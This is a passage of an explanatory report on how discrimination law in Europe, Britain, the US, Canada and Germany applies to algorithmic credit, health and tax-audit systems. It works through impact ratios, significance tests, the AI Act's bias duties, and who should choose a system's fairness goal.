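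The lender that approved 50% of applicants from group A and 35% from group B used a neutral practice, a score with a single cut-off. If group B is an ethnic minority, a court would have to decide whether the 15-point gap amounts to a particular disadvantage, because neither the directives nor the Equality Act sets a threshold. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria had installed its meters more than six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not read them. The EU's Court of Justice held that a particular disadvantage need not be serious or obvious, as long as it falls particularly on people of one ethnic origin.

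An older British case shows how hard it is to settle on a number. Employees could once claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985. The ratio is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice thought the gap appeared too small to show discrimination under the wording then in force, but said a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for years. A majority of the House of Lords later decided that the gap had persisted long enough, but held that the government had justified the rule.

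A threshold can also mislead because the ratio between two groups depends on which outcome is counted. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is about 0.95, and the difference looks trivial. But the second group is refused at twice the rate, 10% against 5%. A court that fixed a ratio would have to decide which outcome to count and how to treat small samples. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, British courts have mostly resisted such rules and consider statistics in context.

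Claimants do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), candidates from ethnic minorities passed a civil service promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew the reason. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to find one, though they still had to show that the test caused the disadvantage. People who challenge a learned model can therefore contest its score as a whole without identifying the variable responsible.

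### Why proportionality resists a formula

The lender should easily be able to show a legitimate aim, since Sargeant and Magnusson note that British courts accept the protection of loan repayments as one. Its means are harder to defend. A score that barely predicts repayment would not be appropriate, and an accurate score is unnecessary if a less harmful practice would serve the aim as well. A practice with no such substitute can still be unjustified. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court that even if high meters were the only effective way to stop tampering, it must consider whether they harmed residents out of proportion to that aim.

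Suppose the lender could retrain its model without one variable. It would still approve 440 people, but the mix would change:

| | Current model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from A | 300 (50%) | 282 (47%) |
| Approved from B | 140 (35%) | 158 (39.5%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Approved from A, and would repay | 270 | 250 |
| Approved from B, and would repay | 126 | 137 |
| Approved, and would not repay | 44 | 53 |

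The retrained model gives loans to 11 more creditworthy people in group B and 20 fewer in group A, and nine more loans go bad. Whether it is disproportionate to keep the current model depends on how much nine bad loans cost this lender, how much a refusal harms a borrower, and whether a third option, such as manual review of borderline applications, would do better than either model. There is no agreed way to weigh the lender's losses against the harm to borrowers, so two reasonable judges could disagree. A lender cannot program the court's judgement in advance, because it will depend on the evidence in the particular case.

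Europe also puts the burden of persuasion on the defendant, who has to prove that its practice is proportionate, whereas under Title VII the claimant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In Europe, the lender would therefore need a good reason for not having tried the retrained model. Sargeant and Magnusson add that the alternatives a court considers may include giving up the algorithm altogether.

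They do offer a formula for part of the problem. It tests whether the average error in a model's estimates, p̂ − p, is the same across groups for people who are alike on legitimate factors, where p is a person's true probability of repaying and p̂ is the model's estimate. In their view, the law can accept some true differences between groups, but a lender is responsible for errors that its own modelling introduces. Comparing approval rates misses this useful distinction. However, nobody can observe the true probability, and someone must first decide which factors are legitimate, which is much of what the parties would dispute.

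### Direct discrimination and close proxies

A defendant usually cannot justify direct discrimination, even if the motive was benign or the characteristic does predict the outcome. As Lady Hale put it in a British case that Sargeant and Magnusson quote, "the law admits of no defence". In 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums. The main exception to this rule is age, where the defendant can argue justification, and there are narrower statutory exemptions.

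A Finnish tribunal applied the rule to a credit score in 2018. A man had applied for credit to buy building materials online, and the company refused him because of a score that used his sex, first language, age and place of residence. He had no record of missed payments and would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found discrimination and ordered the company to stop, under threat of a €100,000 fine.

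Removing the characteristic does not always solve the problem, because courts treat an exact proxy as the characteristic itself. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the rule never mentioned sex. Pregnancy is another exact proxy for sex. Sargeant and Magnusson find the same approach to exact proxies in EU law.

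Most variables in a credit model correlate only loosely with a characteristic, and these normally raise a question of indirect discrimination, though some do not raise even that. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU. The Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It is unclear how courts would treat a model that combines hundreds of loose proxies and in effect infers a person's sex almost perfectly. The requirement of an exact correspondence suggests that this would not be direct discrimination, but the distinction would be slight, and a cautious designer would not rely on it.

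The rule protects both groups. If the lender lowered its cut-off for group B, refused applicants from group A could claim direct discrimination unless the change fell within the narrow limits on positive action. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that UK law does not forbid developers from knowing or considering a protected characteristic, but that there is no guidance on when an automated system may use one.

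### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the companies that develop AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Most of the relevant duties concern high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment and for assessing a person's creditworthiness. The Act generally does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a hand-written age cut-off like the one alleged against iTutorGroup would fall under discrimination law alone.

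Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the EU's AI Act as amended this year. Under Article 10(2)(f), providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They should pay particular attention where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This happens in lending, because a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Article 10(2)(g) requires providers to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions.

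The Act does not say which measure of fairness to use. Article 9(8) requires providers to test a system against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. In the example, the lender's supplier could choose predictive parity and pass the model, while another supplier could choose equal true positive rates and reject it. Each might be able to defend its choice under the Act, but neither choice would settle a claim of indirect discrimination.

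Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and override its output. A loan officer who reviews applications one at a time may catch an absurd refusal, but will not see that the system refuses group B more often, because that requires looking at the totals.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The lender is covered, but a private employer that screens résumés generally is not. The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how the system will be overseen,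 and what happens if the risks materialise. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority. The article does not require deployers to compare approval rates, and it does not set a level of disparity at which they must not use the system.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that installs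 a model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore avoid the new duties for years, though it would still be subject to discrimination law.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists November 2026 as the planned date for the draft's English version. The entry describes the scope as including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final standard keeps that wording, providers and deployers would still decide much of what counts as bias, and the standard would mainly govern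 how they test for it.

The process for writing the standards has also drawn criticism. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, questions whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible, decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if an earlier consultation went well, and that any comments would be held for the next version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called for more openness in how the standards are developed.

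### Britain's equality duty and the *Bridges* case

*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* is the leading case on how Britain's Public Sector Equality Duty applies to software. The police had been scanning crowds with live facial recognition and comparing the faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping and later at a protest. He challenged the practice, and the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020.

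The police had carried out an equality assessment, but it did not consider whether the software might make more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court understood the manufacturer's position but held that it did not excuse the police. They could not delegate the duty, and they had never checked the software for bias themselves or through an independent party. The court also held that having an officer review each match before anyone was stopped was not enough, because people make mistakes too.

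An officer gave evidence about the sex and race of people the system matched. The court found this evidence of little use because the software deleted the images of everyone else almost immediately. Without knowing how many women and men had walked past the cameras, nobody could calculate how often the system misidentified each group.

The court did not find that the software was biased, and did not need to, because the duty concerns the process a public body follows. A public body can therefore breach the duty by failing to investigate a system that is in fact fair, and it can comply with the duty and still lose a claim of indirect discrimination. The duty would not normally apply to a private lender, but a council that bought the lender's software to allocate hardship loans would have to investigate whether it was biased, which the police had not done.

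### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. The Treasury Board, which oversees the management of government, introduced it in 2019 and amended it in June 2025. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, before putting a system into use, and must publish the result. The score places the system at one of four levels, ranging from minor, easily reversible effects to very serious, irreversible ones.

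At every level, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch and then monitor the results. Requirements such as peer review become stricter as the level rises, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. The directive sets the amount of scrutiny according to the stakes but, like the AI Act, does not specify a fairness measure.

The directive does not bind banks, but the Canadian Human Rights Act does. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the modern test for discrimination in *Meiorin* (1999), the case of a forest firefighter who lost her job because she was 49 seconds too slow on a 2.5-kilometre run. The court ruled for her because the government had not shown that this level of fitness was necessary to do the job safely. It also replaced the separate defences for direct and indirect discrimination with a single test. The defendant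 must show that its standard is rationally connected to its purpose, that it adopted the standard in good faith, and that it could not accommodate the people affected without undue hardship. The court extended the test to services later that year. A bank with the lender's figures would have to show that approving more of group B's creditworthy applicants would cause undue hardship, and nine more bad loans might not be enough.

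### The German reform

Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), which has implemented the EU's equality directives since 2006. The federal government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), dates from May. In June the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, objected that the act does not define algorithmic discrimination and asked whether the rules on proof needed to change. The government replied that the act is technology-neutral and forbids unjustified disadvantage whether a person or an AI system causes it (Bundesregierung, 2026). It currently saw no need to change the burden of proof.

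The bill had its first reading in June and a committee hearing on 5 October (von Stosch, 2026, *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*). In November, Lorch and Streitbörger criticised the draft for omitting algorithmic discrimination (2026, *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*). They cite a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its facial recognition software did not recognise him.

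The government is right that the existing prohibition covers such cases, and a new definition would probably change few results. Proving discrimination is the more serious problem. EU law shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice required an employer with an opaque pay system to prove that the system was fair once women had shown that they earned less on average. But a rejected applicant rarely has such averages. In *Meister* (2012), a German case, the court held that an applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, although a refusal to disclose anything may count as evidence.

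The Bundesregierung accepts that victims usually do not know how a system works. It expects courts to require defendants to explain themselves, as they do in other cases where one side holds the information, and it proposes to wait and see. It also relies on Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions. That article can help an individual get a human review, but not find out how the system treats other people like her.

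### Where the lender's answer could differ

If the loans are ordinary consumer credit, the European and American answers may differ because US federal credit rules no longer recognise disparate impact. In the EU or the UK, a borrower from group B could bring a claim of indirect race discrimination based on the same figures. For home loans, the Fair Housing Act still allows a comparable claim in the United States.

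Legal coverage also depends on which protected characteristic group B's members share. If they shared a religion rather than an ethnic origin, the EU's equality directives would not cover their loans, though the Equality Act and many national laws would. A 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, bans discrimination more broadly and may fill part of this gap.

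If a retrained model predicted repayment just as well and approved more of group B, the lender would have trouble defending its current model under the European test. It would also have trouble under the traditional American test if it refused to switch. The tests are more likely to give different results for the model that produces nine more bad loans. An American court that required an equally effective alternative would probably let the lender keep its current model, whereas a European court could decide that the lender should bear a modest cost.

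Access to evidence may also differ. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the claimants could not obtain the company's bias tests because they were legally privileged. Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended, gives public bodies that enforce equality law the right to go through market surveillance authorities to obtain the documentation that the Act requires. The article gives borrowers no such right, so a lot will depend on whether equality bodies have the staff and expertise to use theirs.

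## Setting the goal where the law leaves a choice

The law usually leaves a lender several designs to choose from. For home loans in the United States, for example, the lender could probably keep its current model or switch to the retrained one. Hospitals and tax agencies often have even more freedom, because the statutes that govern them contain few rules on how software should rank people. Someone has to decide what the system predicts, which groups to compare, which errors matter most and how much accuracy or money to give up.

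### Predicting cost instead of illness

A learned system predicts whatever outcome its designers choose from past records. The outcome they care about is often missing from those records, so they use a substitute.

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complex needs, and buy software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a defensible choice because sicker patients generally cost more, billing records are fairly complete, and the programmes exist partly to save money.

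The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients.

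*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates how many people this affected by simulating a different selection. In the simulation, sicker Black patients just below the cut-off replaced healthier white patients just above it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary fairness test, such as checking calibration against cost, could have missed the problem because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers trained new models on the same data, changing only the outcome being predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the developer, the researchers then tested a model that combined cost and health. Black patients had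 been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the combined model reduced that gap by 84%.

Illness counts can also be inaccurate, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. Biden-era White House guidance, now archived, advised institutions to consider whether the target measure was valid before deciding to use a system.

### Which tax errors to look for

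The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faced a similar choice about its tax audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood. They calculated the disparity in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other to overstate it, and estimated that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

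Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants of every race more than most other taxpayers. But even among claimants, it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. The magazine Nonprofit Quarterly reported that Black taxpayers accounted for 21% of EITC claims but 43% of EITC audits. Differences in underreported tax did not explain this. When the researchers divided claimants into ten bands by the amount they underreported, they found that the IRS had audited Black claimants more often in every band.

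This was largely because the IRS's main audit programme for claimants looked for overclaimed credits, such as those claimed for a child who lived elsewhere for most of the year. Other claimants conceal business income, sometimes so much that they appear to qualify for the credit. Returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules about children, while the claimants who underreported the most tax, often by hiding business income, were disproportionately not Black.

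Elzayn and colleagues tested other selection rules on nearly 72,000 random IRS audits. They used random audits because ordinary ones reveal errors only on returns the IRS already suspected. Their simulated system selected Black claimants more often than others when it looked for overclaimed credits, but less often than others when it looked for the largest amount of unpaid tax from any source.

The IRS had financial and political reasons for its choice. It conducted 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by post, which is cheap, and business income is harder to check that way. Looking for all unpaid tax would uncover more of it but cost more per audit. The high audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved funding for the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, but it does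 not directly restrict the IRS from changing how many claimants it audits in ordinary enforcement.

The prediction model seems to have added to the disparity, because the gap in audits was larger than the difference in overclaiming would explain. This may be because information such as custody records predicts errors less well for some groups. There is suggestive evidence that modifying the model while keeping the same target could narrow the gap without missing many more overclaimed credits.

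In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. In September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits focused on the EITC and several other refundable credits, and changes to how the agency selected EITC cases. The cut would spare many families a frozen refund, but it would not necessarily reduce the racial disparity in selection. If the IRS halved every claimant's audit rate, the ratio of Black claimants' rate to other claimants' rate would stay the same. The changes to selection are more likely to affect that ratio.

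Changing the outcome also avoids the legal risk of setting a separate cut-off for one group, because a hospital that ranks everyone by illness applies one rule to all of them. The IRS could not easily have set separate cut-offs by race, because it does not know taxpayers' race.

### Which groups to compare

Elzayn and colleagues compared Black taxpayers with everyone else, and the data they used to estimate race counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black. Their main result therefore does not show whether the IRS audited Hispanic taxpayers more than white taxpayers. An agency that wanted to know would have to compare those two groups separately.

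The choice of population matters too. An official in charge of the overall audit programme needs to compare audit rates by race among all taxpayers, because that comparison includes the effect of concentrating audits on the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which Black workers claim more often. An engineer working on EITC selection needs to compare only claimants, treating that policy as fixed and examining how the IRS chooses among them.

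An equity goal can also cover people whom discrimination law does not protect. The White House recommended including rural residents and people affected by persistent poverty, as well as groups that share a protected characteristic.

Results for broad groups can hide differences within those groups. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups: men in A, women in A, men in B and women in B. It approves 60 men and 40 women from A, and 40 men and 60 women from B. The approval rate is 50% for men, for women, for A and for B, but women in A and men in B are approved at a rate of 40%, compared with 60% for the others. Testing every combination would produce small samples and many chance differences, so an institution should choose its comparisons in advance and record its reasons.

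### Weighing errors and costs

The harm an error does depends on how the institution uses the prediction. The White House described a dropout-prediction model that more than 500 universities had used. The model included race as a predictor and was up to four times as likely to label Black students high-risk as otherwise similar white students. Wrongly giving a student a high score wastes some money if the score brings free tutoring, but she may lose a career if an adviser uses it to steer her away from mathematics.

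For a lender, the relative cost of errors determines the cut-off. Suppose, as *Classification* did, that a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. If an applicant has probability p of repaying, the lender expects to gain p and lose 6(1 − p). It breaks even when

p = 6(1 − p), so p = 6/7, or about 86%.

A lender that considers only its own profit would refuse an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. If the lender decides that wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant does as much harm as a good loan earns in profit, approving someone who will repay is worth two units instead of one, and the cut-off becomes 6/8, or 75%. The applicant now gets the loan, although neither the model nor the data has changed.

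On the same figures, the retrained model would cost the lender nearly half its profit. The current model approves 396 people who repay and 44 who do not, for a profit of 396 − (6 × 44), or 132 units. The retrained model approves 387 who repay and 53 who do not, for a profit of 69 units. If a bad loan cost only twice what a good one earned, profit would fall from 308 to 281 units, or about 9%. A board willing to give up 10% of profit would accept the change in the second case but not in the first. The estimated cost of a default therefore needs as much scrutiny as the choice of fairness measure.

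### Correcting kidney waiting times

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets national rules for organ transplants in the United States, adopted an explicit equity goal in 2022. Doctors usually estimate kidney function by applying a formula to a blood test result. For years, common formulas raised the estimate for Black patients. One formula from 2009 multiplied it by 1.159 because Black participants in the underlying research had, on average, better measured kidney function than others with the same blood test result.

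Patients who are not on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If a Black patient's estimate would have been 18 without the multiplier, the formula gave 20.9, so her waiting time did not start. It would have started only when her estimate without the multiplier fell to about 17.3. If her function was falling by two units a year, her waiting time would have started about 16 months later than that of a non-Black patient with the same test results.

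In July 2022 the network required hospitals to stop using race-based estimates for transplant candidates. This did not restore the waiting time that Black candidates had already lost under the old formula, so from January 2023 the network gave hospitals a year to notify their patients, identify the Black candidates affected, and apply to have their waiting times corrected. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 candidates had received corrections by mid-March, averaging two years each. More than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant. Some would have received one anyway, so the policy accounts for only part of that total. A better estimate of its effect would compare the transplant rate of corrected candidates with that of similar candidates whose waiting times did not change.

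For Black patients, the race-free formula replaced an overestimate of kidney function with an underestimate of similar size, and for other patients it increased the error. Inker and colleagues, who published it in 2021, compared both formulas with direct measurements. The 2009 formula overestimated function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The earlier error could delay a Black patient's transplant, while the new one could bring forward the patient's place on the list but also affect other decisions, such as drug doses. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduced these errors, so better measurement could ease the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment.

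The two policies also used race differently, since the new formula applies one rule to everyone and the correction was open only to Black candidates. Because donated kidneys are limited, crediting one person with extra waiting time can move another down the list. The best defence of the correction is that it restored time an earlier racial rule had taken away, and that hospitals had to show the rule had delayed the particular candidate. This is a narrower basis than a general preference for an underserved group.

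KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have abandoned race-based tools.

### The federal rule on clinical tools

A federal health regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, now covers such formulas directly. It implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Under the regulation, providers must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools" (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). The term includes non-automated tools, so a formula on paper counts if staff use it to support clinical decisions.

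Since 1 May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule does not ban such inputs outright or prescribe a fairness measure. A hospital could keep using age in a heart-risk score, for example, if it had made reasonable efforts to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

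The rule was still in force in July 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation on 22 October 2025, but only so far as they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, and 92.210 is not among them.

In late July, the Department of Health and Human Services removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations but left its rule on clinical tools (92.210) in place. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aging services providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. However, section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so there is room to argue about whether the rule still covers a neutral tool that unintentionally disadvantages Black patients.

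The duty to search for protected characteristics would not cover a tool whose only input was past spending. The general ban on discrimination might cover it, depending on how a court resolved the question about Title VI. A hospital could therefore review every tool that uses race and still miss the kind of problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the cost-prediction software.

HHS also removed a provision that let funded bodies give special consideration to race so that underserved groups could benefit more from a programme. Hospitals pursuing equity now have less regulatory support for using race directly. The section 1557 regulation still allows them to take "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that have limited a group's participation. Choosing a better measure of illness for all patients fits that description more easily than adding points for one race.

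### Who should decide

Those who favour letting an institution set its own goal usually argue that it knows the service best. A hospital knows how many nurses its care programme has and what they can do for a patient, and it can change a poor target without waiting for new legislation. Leslie and colleagues argue that people interpret fairness in many ways and that how it applies depends on context, which also counts against imposing one measure on every service. The White House left much of the decision to the body governing or using a system, but asked it to document disparities and justify continuing to use the system.

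HHS has a different reason for not imposing statistical goals. Like the Office of Legal Counsel, it argues that pressure to reduce disparities leads institutions to use race. Paula Stannard, who directs its civil rights office, said the department would not pressure them to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". This is a reasonable objection to a fixed racial quota, but a weaker one to changing what a system predicts. Ranking patients by illness does not require sorting them by race, even if a racial comparison revealed the need for the change. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

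Leaving the choice to an institution is a problem because the institution may be harmed by only one kind of error. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but the person it wrongly refuses bears most of the harm of the refusal. Competition makes this worse, since a lender that accepts more defaults for the sake of fairness may lose business to one that does not. A hospital may not have chosen the goal if its supplier had already picked the outcome the system predicts. Institutions can also keep their methods secret. The IRS has good reason to hide details that would help people evade audits, but that secrecy also makes it harder for the public to challenge the agency's priorities.

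Legislatures have the clearest authority to settle conflicts between groups, and their rules bind competitors equally. But they rarely discuss details such as the target of a prediction model, and a political bargain can have effects that its makers did not examine. The 1997 deal on tax credits set an enforcement priority, but researchers did not estimate its effect on Black taxpayers until 2023. Regulators can work in more detail, but their aims can shift quickly with a change of administration, as they did at HHS.

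People affected by a system often know about harms that its designers have overlooked, such as what happens to a family when the IRS freezes its refund. But their interests can conflict. Creditworthy applicants in groups A and B, for example, might prefer different models, and the people who take part in a consultation may mostly be those with the time to attend. Consultation also has little value if the institution has already committed itself. This problem arose in Amsterdam, where a council representing welfare recipients opposed the city's fraud-detection model. Affected people should be able to comment before the institution chooses the outcome, and should get an answer to their objections, but consultation alone cannot settle whose interests should take priority.

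The case for having someone outside the organisation set the goal is strongest where people cannot go elsewhere. Taxpayers cannot choose another tax agency, so elected officials should approve its enforcement priorities in public, even if the technical details stay confidential. Transplant candidates compete for the same organs, so a national body needs to set the rules. If each hospital had decided whether to correct waiting times, a patient's place in the queue would have depended on where she registered. A hospital choosing patients for its own nursing programme has a better claim to set the goal itself, provided it stays within the law and publishes its reasons.

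Whoever has that authority, a named person responsible for the whole service should sign the decision before engineers build the system. A data scientist or supplier cannot properly decide how much profit a lender should give up or which patients a hospital should help first. Leslie and colleagues recommend a "fairness position statement" that explains the chosen criteria in plain language. For the lender, the statement would give the definition of repayment, the groups compared, the assumed cost of a default, the largest acceptable loss of profit and the date of the next review. An impact assessment is a good place to keep it. If defaults turn out to cost twice as much as a good loan earns, rather than the assumed six times, the board can see that its reason for rejecting the retrained model no longer holds.

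## Choosing a measure that answers the legal question

A lender's board can choose equal approval rates or equal error rates as its goal, but no single measure answers all the questions a court must decide in a discrimination claim. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) turned the steps of an American lending claim into criteria for judging simulated models. They measured disparity by the gap in approval rates and looked for alternative models with similar accuracy and a smaller gap. They left out the lender's justification because it depends on the reasons for a policy and how the lender applies it.

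The table shows what common measures can contribute. European courts usually consider justification and alternatives together, as part of proportionality.

| Question for the court | Measures that help | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the group at a disadvantage? | Selection rates, impact ratio, significance test | Whether the comparison covers the right people |
| Did the challenged practice cause it? | Selection rates at each stage; results with one factor removed | Causes outside the defendant's process |
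| Is the practice justified? | Accuracy, calibration, positive predictive value | Whether the aim is important enough to outweigh the harm |
| Would an alternative do less harm? | Selection and error rates of competing models | Cost, and how closely an alternative must match the original |
| Did it harm this claimant? | Her score, recalculated with different inputs | Whether the law treats the difference as discrimination |

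### The four-fifths rule

The best-known measure of disadvantage is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the *Uniform Guidelines* that the EEOC now plans to rescind. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. The lender approves 300 of group A's 600 applicants and 140 of group B's 400, so its impact ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, which fails because it is below 0.80. To pass, the lender would have to approve 20 more applicants from group B.

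The 80% figure was a compromise. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to Californian guidance from 1972. According to one account of the drafting, some of those involved wanted 70% and others 90%. A simple ratio also suited officials who could not run statistical tests. By 1978 the EEOC faced an estimated 80,000 investigations a year, and the rule helped federal agencies find the most serious cases.

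The ratio depends heavily on how selective an employer is. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with another that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, and the second passes with 0.81. But the gap in hiring rates amounts to five jobs per 1,000 Black applicants at the first employer and 170 at the second.

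An impact ratio also describes only one cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and software shortlists 50 of each, giving a ratio of 1. If the recruiter interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview, giving a ratio of 0.25.

### Adding a significance test

The four-fifths rule takes no account of how many people applied. A significance test estimates how often a gap at least as large would appear by chance if both groups had the same underlying chance of approval. A common version calculates

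**z = (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n<sub>A</sub> + 1/n<sub>B</sub>)]**

where p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the two approval rates, n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of applicants, and p is the approval rate for everyone together. For the lender, p is 440/1,000, or 0.44. The denominator is about 0.032, so z is 0.15/0.032, or about 4.7. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about three times in a million. Statisticians often treat a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to a z above 1.96.

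Suppose a smaller lender approves 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 7 of 20 from group B. The rates and the ratio are the same as before, but z is only about 1, and chance would produce such a gap roughly one time in three. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a probability of about one in two. If the lender had approved one more person from group B, its ratio would have been 0.80, enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

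A range of plausible values is more informative than a pass-or-fail result. For the large lender, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 21 percentage points. For the small one, it runs from 15 points in group B's favour to 45 points against it. The small lender therefore has too little data to show whether it treats the groups equally.

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. If a company approves 50% of 100,000 applicants from one group and 49% of 100,000 from another, z is about 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98. Many US courts have therefore considered whether the gap is large enough to matter (practical significance) as well as whether it is statistically significant. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can show adverse impact if it is significant in both senses, and a larger one may not if the numbers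 are small.

US courts have not adopted a fixed threshold. In 1988 the Supreme Court called the four-fifths rule only a rule of thumb. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), which concerned a police drug test that nearly all officers passed, a federal appeals court let Black officers rely on statistically significant results even though the test satisfied the four-fifths rule. Gillis and colleagues report that courts disagree about whether a claimant must show practical significance. They also cite a suggestion that a ratio below 0.90 should count as practically significant in lending.

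Even a very high z only makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. A justified practice or real differences between the applicants could still explain it.

### How software turned a rule of thumb into a definition

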